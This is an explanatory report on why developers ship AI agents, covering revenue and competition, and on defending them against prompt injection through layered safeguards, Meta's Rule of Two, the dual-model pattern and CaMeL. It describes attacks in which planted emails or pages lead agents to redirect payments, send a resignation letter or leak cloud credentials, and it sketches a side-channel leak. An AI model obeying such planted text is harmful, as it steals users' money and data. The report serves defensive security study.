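Anthropic also has spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within twelve months is slightly more than four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which comes to $67.8 billion. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic therefore needs customers who use its models heavily, and agents use them more heavily than chat does.

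Heavy use can also cost a developer money. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while its revenue grew by 47%. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, from the German finance site finanzen.net, the company attributes this mainly to buying $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

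### How fast sales have grown

Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast since it released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and The Paypers relays a lower figure that a source gave Reuters a month later.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
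| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Near $70 billion a year (run rate) | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion a year (run rate) | One unnamed source, Reuters |

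The two OpenAI figures cannot both be right unless the sources meant different things by revenue. The Reuters source said OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, so Axios's sources may have given a projection. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

The companies' revenues are also hard to compare because they may count sales differently. Futurum Group points out that Anthropic's accounting makes its headline figures look larger than those of companies that report net revenue. If a cloud provider sells $100 of Claude and keeps part of the money, gross revenue includes the full $100, while net revenue includes only the part Anthropic receives.

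*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. According to the Indian Express, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had to record the charge because it had issued notes that convert into shares, and their estimated value rose along with the company's. The operating loss of $693 million is a better measure of how the business is doing.

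Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on problems with Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressing customers. If he is right, business customers move their spending quickly when a competitor's agent improves.

### Rivals are building the same thing

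Anthropic and OpenAI have closely matching agents: Claude Code and Codex, Cowork and ChatGPT Work, Duet and dots. Brockman said OpenAI had been increasing its sales to businesses in competition with Anthropic, including by pushing Codex. The Paypers reports that OpenAI also hurried to raise money from investors before Anthropic's listing.

Outside analysts consider coding agents important in the competition between AI developers. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) argued in July, in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, that Claude Code had made Anthropic the clear winner at turning AI models into a profitable business. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of the business coding market at 54%, and regards the product, more than Claude's lead on coding tests, as Anthropic's protection against competitors. A company that has built an agent into how it tests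 and releases software has a reason to keep it when a slightly better model appears elsewhere, so a developer that arrives late has to persuade customers to rebuild their systems.

This helps explain why a developer might release an agent before solving prompt injection. If it waits, a competitor wins the customers and may keep them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced models on its own, because it believes a slowdown would work only across the whole industry. Even under this competition, the prospectus shows that Anthropic delayed training one powerful model over security concerns.

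Competition is a weaker justification. It explains why each company would lose by holding back alone, but it doesn't show that customers are better off when neither holds back. Every release by one company also gives the other a new reason to hurry.

### Agents help build the next models

Fourth, agents can help developers build their next models. Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to describe each version of Claude helping to build the next. According to Infobae, Claude already helps with experiments, produces and processes training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. Anthropic credits the process with "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. Mowshowitz calls this the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed at this.

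The figures for Claude's share of the programming all come from inside Anthropic, and they do not form a clean series.

| Month in 2026 | Share written by AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | Programming to build Anthropic's products |
| May | Over 80% | Code merged into the company's shared codebase |
| September | Over 90% | Contributions to the company's code |

The January figure comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the May figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the September figure from the prospectus. The figures probably count different things, because as a single series they would mean that AI's share fell in the spring while the models improved. Infobae notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not make clear how much of Claude's code goes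 into use without a person correcting it.

Anthropic also says that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, because a long program can do the same job as a short one. The company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, which suggests that it still has plenty of work for people.

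Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic has tried to measure the rest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might well overrate work done by similar models. Changing the rating models could also shift the figure even if the work stayed the same.

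OpenAI instead measures effort. By its own count, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. This ratio shows how much its researchers rely on agents, but it counts a day spent on a failed experiment the same as a day that led to a discovery. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

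Both companies benefit from reporting high figures. Infobae cites the trade outlet AI News Today, which noted that the 90% figure is also advertising, since Anthropic sells the coding agent that supposedly does nearly all its engineering. But a developer may act on an inflated figure as readily as on an accurate one. Anthropic has told investors that its position depends on closing the loop, and OpenAI has set itself a target date. If the companies believe what they say, they would keep improving agents even if few customers wanted them.

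The research motive also affects the products. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it gives customers the same building blocks it uses for its own applications, so the engineers who want a better research assistant are also improving much of the technology in Claude Code and Cowork.

### What customers get for the money

Businesses are adopting agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue had moved beyond trials of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

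The two McKinsey results are compatible. A large company may need a year or more to change how it works after adopting a new tool. Competition can also force a firm to pass the gain to its customers through lower prices, leaving its profit unchanged. The agents may also save time that nobody puts to profitable use. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it relies on what managers report.

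Researchers can study productivity more closely in software, because they can count both what programmers do and what they finish. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

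A large gain in coding speed can produce only a small gain in releases. Suppose a release takes ten working days, with 3.6 spent writing code and 6.4 spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), the writing takes about 1.3 days and the release takes 7.7, so the team produces releases 30% faster (10/7.7 ≈ 1.3). The 3.6 and 6.4 days were chosen to fit this result, but the principle holds for any task in which an agent speeds up only one part. Further gains would have to come from the other 6.4 days, and handing that work to an agent means trusting it to judge its own work.

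The download figures are harder to dismiss, because downloads should have risen along with releases if AI had let programmers build software that people had been waiting for. People may have limited time for new software, or the extra releases may be minor. However, the figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, which probably accounts for much of the work by paid coding agents.

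Some of the doubt comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. He is investing heavily in AI and has little reason to understate its progress, so his remark deserves some weight. But he made it before OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models that now run dots and Duet.

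None of this makes the spending on Claude or ChatGPT irrational. A customer who increases spending ninefold in a year presumably expects something in return, and programmers can often see whether an agent saves them time. Revenue is good evidence that businesses find agents worth paying for, and so it largely explains why developers prioritise them. It is weaker evidence of what customers gain, because firms also buy new technology to experiment or to keep up with competitors.

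There is even less evidence about people like the joinery firm's owner. Most of the evidence concerns large companies and software, where a failed test can expose a mistake before it does much damage. Duet and dots are too new for anyone to have measured whether they leave a small business better off. The developer and the owner also face different risks. With usage pricing, the developer earns money from every step of the invoice run, whether the £1,840 reaches the timber merchant or a stranger. After a theft, the developer could lose her as a customer and some of its reputation, but she would first have to find another £1,840 to pay the merchant.

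## The case for releasing agents behind layers of safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum accept that some attempts to manipulate agents will succeed. They favour releasing agents anyway, behind overlapping safeguards that make successful attacks rarer and limit the damage from each one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If so, a developer that waits for a complete fix will probably never release an agent, just as banks and email providers could not have opened if they had first had to eliminate fraud.

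Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two gives a rough expected loss. If one in 10,000 of the joinery firm's invoice runs ended in the theft of £1,840, the expected loss would be about 18p a run, which the owner might happily accept to save an hour's work. If the thief could instead empty an account holding £40,000, the expected loss at the same failure rate would be £4 a run, and a single theft might close the firm.

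Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access is now routine, because forgoing capable agents now means giving up more. However, Anthropic judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great to release the model in April 2026. It expects models of similar ability to become suitable for release once defenders have strengthened critical systems.

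### The customer service comparison

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and others threaten the worker. The employer gives the worker rules to follow but expects some of the lies to work, so its software caps the refund each customer can receive, even one who has completely fooled the worker.

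Suppose 1,000 fraudsters try to trick a shop's AI agent, 2% of them succeed, and the shop caps each loss at £50. The shop loses at most £1,000. Halving the success rate through better training would cut that maximum by £500, and so would halving the cap, but the shop can be sure only of the cap.

OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that would apply to a human worker in the same position. The joinery firm would probably let a new bookkeeper pay known suppliers, but not change a supplier's bank details and pay the new account on the same day. A harness with that rule would stop the £1,840 theft whether or not the hostile email deceived the model.

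The comparison with human staff works better for money than for data. A firm can cap a refund and perhaps recover the money, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list. A trick that fools a model may also work against many of its users, whereas one that fools a worker harms only one shop. But the developer can correct the model for all users at once, which no shop can do with its staff.

### Two kinds of control

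A probabilistic control, such as a trained model or a classifier, usually works but sometimes misjudges. A deterministic control is a fixed rule in ordinary software, so it gives the same result however persuasive the hostile text is.

Suppose training fails to stop 5% of attacks, a classifier misses 20% and users wrongly approve 50%. If these failures were independent, only 0.5% of attacks would get past all three (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5). An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100). In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, attackers' success rate rises from roughly 0.1% on one attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. The layers' failures are also unlikely to be independent, since an email that reads like ordinary business may fool the model, the classifier and the user. In the worst case, every attack that got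 past the training would also get past the other two layers, and 5% would succeed, the same as with training alone.

A deterministic rule is no easier to bypass after repeated attempts, but it protects only against what it covers, and it can block legitimate work. A ban on paying new accounts, for example, would also stop the joinery firm from paying a new supplier. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends combining both kinds of safeguard.

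| Layer | Kind of control | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Probabilistic | Whether the model obeys outside text |
| Automated red-teaming | A test that improves the other layers | Weaknesses the developer has not yet found |
| Classifiers | Probabilistic | Hostile text coming in, unwanted actions going out |
| Link checks | Mostly deterministic | Data leaving inside web addresses |
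| Sandboxing | Deterministic | Files, programs and networks within reach |
| Confirmation | Mixed | Sensitive actions |
| Logged-out browsing | Deterministic | Use of the user's accounts |
| Lockdown Mode | Deterministic | Connections to the outside world |

### Training and testing the model

The first safeguard against a hostile email is the model's training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the sources a model has to rank: safety policies, developer guidance, user requests and information found online. OpenAI trains its models to follow the more trusted source when these conflict. If a user asks only for a price and a web page tells the agent to forward her mail, the agent should follow her request. Parker explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) that Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses spotlighting,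 a way of presenting outside text that steers the model towards the user's instructions.

Ranking sources helps when two instructions conflict. The hostile invoice contains only a false claim that the timber merchant has changed banks, which doesn't contradict the owner's instruction to pay the merchant. A model that ranked its sources perfectly could therefore still act on that claim.

Ranking also fails when the attacker reaches the agent through its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic says a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

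Developers look for the remaining weaknesses by attacking their own systems, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI has automated this for its browser agent, using reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks that work. The model drafts a hostile text, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it using a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI thinks that seeing the agent's reasoning gives it an advantage over outsiders, who cannot.

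The automated attacker managed to trick the agent into harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and released it to everyone who used Atlas, its browser at the time. Google runs automated tests on Chrome, focusing on attacks that could reach many people through adverts or social media and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as by making payments. It also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws. Such testing can't show that no weaknesses remain, and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

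### Checking text and actions

Classifiers check what the agent reads. OpenAI can update its automated monitors rapidly, so they are useful against newly discovered attacks. In Chrome, a classifier examines every page the agent sees and blocks actions based on content it flags as an attack on the model. Anthropic also favours inspecting tool results live, because when a hostile result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, and a later review may find nothing wrong.

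These checks catch text that resembles known attacks. OpenAI says they usually miss persuasive messages such as the email about a company restructuring.

Google therefore also checks what the agent proposes to do. Its User Alignment Critic is a second model that approves or rejects each action based on the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the agent must plan again or hand control back to the user. According to Google Cloud, the critic now protects Chrome's auto browse feature. Its design draws partly on CaMeL, a research system described in the next section.

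At the joinery firm, a critic of this kind might reject the change to the merchant's bank details, since the owner never asked for it. It would be less likely to reject the payment, because she wanted to pay the timber merchant £1,840.

Stricter classifiers interrupt more legitimate work, which limits how strict developers can make them. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier approves commands on the user's behalf. It catches about 83% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If these errors were independent, a run of 200 harmless commands would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block.

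### Limiting where data can go

The web requests that Willison warns about can leak data because a site's owner can read every address an agent requests, including any private details in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company does not rely on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may forward visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

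OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address against a list compiled by a separate program that explores the public web, as a search engine does. That program has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address on its list is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, and ChatGPT can load it automatically. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

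A page at a recorded address can still contain lies or hostile instructions. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023 calls Safe Url a significant improvement, but says small amounts of information can still escape. He notes that it protects only products whose developers apply it. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. Checking web addresses also doesn't prevent leaks through an email or a payment reference.

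Sandboxing limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Claude Code's sandbox lets it change files only in the project's folder and blocks network access by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that contains little beyond the folder the user chose. The user's credentials stay outside, so code running in the machine can't steal them.

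A hijacked agent can still damage the chosen folder, and each account the user connects extends its reach. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could get Claude to send other files to an attacker over a connection that Cowork needs to work. Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly, and it has since tightened the rule for that connection. Isolation also creates a problem for companies, because their security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic supplies event logs afterwards but admits they are no substitute for live monitoring.

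Google applies the same idea to websites. Chrome keeps a set of sites relevant to the task, so an agent buying groceries does not need to open the user's webmail. In the full design, the agent may read some sites but not act on them, and the component that adds sites never sees web content. Google's first version left out the read-only set. Neither approach would stop the theft from the joinery firm, since the owner connected the bank so that the agent could make payments.

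### Asking the user

Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking, which it recognises from a fixed list. It also asks before signing in with a saved password. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message. A fixed list can't cover every such action on every site, so this check partly depends on a model's judgement.

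A prompt helps only if it shows what the attacker has changed, such as the timber merchant's account number. Repeated prompts are also a problem. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and the Forum warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, which shows users the whole plan at the start so they can edit and approve it once. This works well for deciding how to do a task, but it would not expose the hostile invoice, because a plan to pay three suppliers looks the same whether or not one email is false. Anthropic also trains Claude to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous, and finds that Claude does so about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

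### Giving the agent less access

OpenAI offered logged-out browsing in Atlas for tasks such as holiday research. A malicious listing could still lead the agent to recommend the wrong flat, but the agent would have no signed-in account to misuse.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, goes further by trying to stop data from leaving even if hostile text reaches the model. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it disables some features entirely where it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". It released the setting to organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

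With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages. It can't fetch images from the web, download files for analysis, or use agent mode or deep research, its tool for long investigations. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks connected apps from reaching live services or making changes where doing so would conflict with its protections.

Companies that manage their own workspaces can choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises them to exclude untrusted apps completely. It rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, and making changes through one as a high risk if an outsider might see the result, because the change itself could leak data.

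Even with the setting on, hostile text in a saved page or an uploaded file can make ChatGPT's answer wrong, and data might leave through an app that the company has allowed. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex, and a personal user can turn it off for a single chat. It is also of little use to someone who wants an agent. On a personal account, for example, the joinery firm's owner probably couldn't have ChatGPT pay her invoices.

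Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions do not depend on an AI system that hostile text could also manipulate. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that the setting suits people at higher risk, for whom the added protection is worth the lost features. This fits the layered position, in which the right amount of protection varies between users, but it does not settle whether ordinary users can tell which group they belong to.

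### Who is responsible

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers train the model and anticipate how others will use it. Deployers, the companies that offer an agent to users, can restrict its access, isolate it, monitor it and keep records. Tool and harness providers build the parts that connect the agent to other systems, and the websites and shops it visits may be able to detect what it has permission to do. Users decide which tasks to give the agent and which permissions to grant.

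No one party can do all of this, but dividing the work has a weakness because the parties know very different things. A model's developer can't know that the joinery firm always pays the timber merchant into the same account, and the owner can't inspect the model's training. The Forum's list also assigns precautions but not losses, so it doesn't settle who should pay when everyone has taken reasonable care and the money still goes to a stranger.

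Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, objects to the share of safeguarding that falls on users. At Cowork's launch, Anthropic advised users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which he considers unfair to people who are not programmers. Anthropic also advised keeping sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from the agent, but the joinery firm's owner could not do that and still have an agent pay her invoices. OpenAI tells users to watch an agent while it works on a bank's site, which it compares to keeping their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, but an owner who does that saves little time.

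Users can't easily choose a safer product either. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results.

OpenAI argues that users should be able to accept a risk if they understand it. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including network access for Codex, and plans to remove each label once the feature's safeguards are good enough for general use. This approach works better for a programmer deciding whether Codex may use the internet than for someone who has never heard of prompt injection.

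Anthropic answers the objection more directly, arguing that isolation should be stronger when users are less able to supervise the agent. Claude Code could begin with approval prompts because most of its users can read the commands they approve. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Duet's ban on moving money between accounts, even with the user's consent, follows the same principle.

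This is a good answer for files and passwords, which a sandbox can keep out of reach. It is less complete for connected accounts, where the user decides how much access to give and the agent needs some access to be useful. A developer could still set safer defaults, such as refusing to pay an account number that first appeared in an email until the owner has confirmed it by another route. That would protect an owner who knows nothing about prompt injection, but the owner would have to make a phone call whenever a supplier really does change banks.

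## The case for limiting agents by design

Some security researchers think a safeguard that usually works is not good enough. Willison says vendors sell filters that they claim catch 95% of attacks, but that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep changing the wording until one attempt gets through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) makes a comparison with SQL injection, saying that if the usual protections against it failed 1% of the time, attackers would quickly break into the websites that depend on them.

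Developers can instead assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a strict version of this approach: once an agent has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while both the agent and its defences depend on current language models. Computer vision researchers have worked for more than a decade on a similar problem, images altered to fool a classifier, without solving it.

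Companies that favour layered safeguards also use fixed rules, such as sandboxes and Lockdown Mode. OpenAI and Anthropic let the agent attempt many tasks that don't fit inside these rules, relying on training, classifiers and approval prompts. Willison and the researchers behind these designs would instead redesign such tasks, supervise them or leave them to a person.

Past security fixes give their position some support. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers found between 2023 and 2025 that data could be stolen. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. But a vendor can close routes only in its own product, and someone who connects several MCP servers to one agent may create a new route that no vendor has checked.

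### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test for a design. It names three properties that an agent might have:

- **A:** it can process untrusted content.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

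The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's second property also includes access to sensitive systems, and its third also includes changes such as payments, edits and deletions. If the joinery firm's agent could make payments but not send data out, it would pass Willison's test but fail Meta's. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider rule for this reason.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that could be tricked into forwarding the user's private mail. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, run it without any sensitive data, which removes B, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which limits C. For a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, Meta would have the user confirm every reservation and payment. It would also stop the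 assistant from visiting web addresses it had put together itself, since those could contain private details.

An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to company systems, then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. A hostile page may still have influenced the agent, but it can no longer send out what it finds.

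The joinery firm's invoice run needs all three properties, because the agent reads mail from strangers, uses the accounts and the bank, and makes payments. Meta says such an agent must not work on its own and that, at a minimum, a person must approve its actions or the developer must provide another reliable check. The owner could keep her agent, but she would have to approve the payments on Friday. Meta admits that human approval works badly for agents that run in the background, where a prompt would interrupt someone or go unseen.

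Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who approves a warning without reading it. Willison at first accepted Meta's claim that any two of the properties were safe together, but he later changed his mind about one pair. In a Hacker News discussion of his article, he said that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Meta's research assistant has this combination, since it can fill in forms and send many requests to any website. An attacker might use a hostile page to make it post spam or overload someone else's site.

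### Splitting the model in two

The Rule of Two restricts what one agent can do. Another approach divides the work so that the model that can act never reads untrusted content. Willison (2023) proposed using two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

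Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email.

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it but tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

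The privileged model passes the email along without seeing its contents. If the email contains an order to delete the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer directly if the controller can check that it is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's answer could also persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website.

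Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more serious flaw that Willison had missed. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

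The joinery firm could lose £1,840 in the same way. If the plan were to pay each invoice into the account number given on it, the quarantined model would read the stranger's number from the hostile email, and the privileged model would request the payment without seeing the number.

### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to fix this flaw. It protects both the choice of tool calls and the values that go into each one. Willison describes how it works.

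First, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python to carry it out. It does this before anyone has opened an email or document. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program one step at a time.

When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model without tools. The program specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address. A hostile email can still make the answer false, but the program won't treat the answer as a new instruction.

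The interpreter also attaches tags called capabilities to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from another keeps the record of that value's source, so an address that the quarantined model found in an email is still marked as coming from that email several steps later.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy, a set of fixed rules for each tool. A simple policy might always let the agent read mail but let it send mail only to trusted addresses. If the address came from an unknown source, the interpreter asks the user. In the example of Bob's document, the interpreter would stop before sending it to the attacker's address.

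This arrangement also helps with privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the request but none of the user's mail. Reading an address out of an email is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer.

Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't simply add more AI. Its protection comes from deterministic controls (the interpreter and the policy), which makes it the closest equivalent to parameterised queries in databases.

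### The invoice run under CaMeL

On Friday the joinery firm's owner again asks her agent to pay this week's invoices. The privileged model sees only that sentence and the list of tools. In simplified form, it might write this program:

```
messages = search_mail("invoice", since="Monday")
for message in messages:
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier and amount", message)
    supplier = find_supplier(bill.supplier)
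    enter_bill(supplier, bill.amount)
    make_payment(supplier.saved_account, bill.amount)
    send_mail(supplier.saved_address, "Payment is on its way.")
```

The search returns the three genuine invoices and the stranger's email. In that email, the stranger asks the agent to change the timber merchant's bank details, but the program has no step for doing so. The email may well mislead the quarantined model, but the model can return only a supplier's name and an amount. The program then takes the account number from the firm's own records, so the stranger receives nothing.

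The privileged model might instead have written a program that reads the account number from each invoice. If a policy allowed payments only to saved accounts, the interpreter would hold the stranger's payment and ask the owner, because the stranger's number is tagged as coming from an email. It could also tell her why it had stopped, which is more useful than a routine request to approve three payments.

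The tags should also help against agent data injection, where an attacker formats the body of an email to look like a separate message from a trusted address. If the program reads the sender's address from the mail service's own record, the formatting has no effect. If it gets the sender from the quarantined model instead, the trick may still work, but the answer is tagged as coming from the email.

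The stranger can still cause a mistake. The program treats the fourth email as a fourth invoice, so the quarantined model might report that the firm owes the timber merchant another £1,840. The firm would then pay the merchant twice. The merchant is a real supplier and would probably return the money, but the owner would have to notice the mistake first.

A false amount is a harder problem. Suppose the timber merchant's invoice looks genuine but is for £2,840 when the price was £1,840, because someone at the merchant is dishonest or made a typing error. The amount has to come from the invoice, so a policy that rejected every amount from an email would stop all three payments, but one that accepts such amounts lets the extra £1,000 through. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of these designs, shows that agents with two models have the same problem. Although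 hostile text can't add a tool call to a plan written in advance, it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

The firm could add a rule that compares each amount with the matching order in its accounts, which would catch the extra £1,000. The rule wouldn't help with a bill the firm can't predict, such as van hire charged by the mile. Human bookkeepers face the same difficulty, and firms deal with it by asking someone to check unusual bills.

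Tags can also miss a leak. Suppose a program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about a private file and sends one of two fixed messages depending on the answer. Neither message contains private data, so a policy that checks only a message's contents allows both. But if hostile text can make the answer depend on a secret in the file, anyone who sees which message arrived learns something about the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a similar example to show that tags must follow the program's choices as well as its data. One such leak reveals very little, but repeating the step many times could reveal much more.

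CaMeL also has practical limits. The privileged model must write a program that covers whatever it may find. If the van-hire company has no record in the accounts, the program fails unless it includes a step for that case, whereas an ordinary agent could read the result and try something else. CaMeL therefore fails some tasks that a less restricted agent could finish. The model must also know which tools exist, so a hostile tool description could presumably affect the program. The design protects the user more fully from strangers' emails than from a dishonest tool that she installed.

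Someone also has to write and update the policies. The researchers acknowledge that this burdens users, who may also tire of approval prompts. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, so he doubts that ordinary users can write good rules. He hopes for sensible defaults and a clear interface. The joinery firm's owner would probably never write the rule "pay only saved accounts" herself, but the company that makes her accounting software could write it once for all its customers.

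### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that keep untrusted content away from an agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's designers, describe six such designs.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results | Any action not on the list, and any response to what comes back |
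| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email | The chance to change the plan after a surprise |
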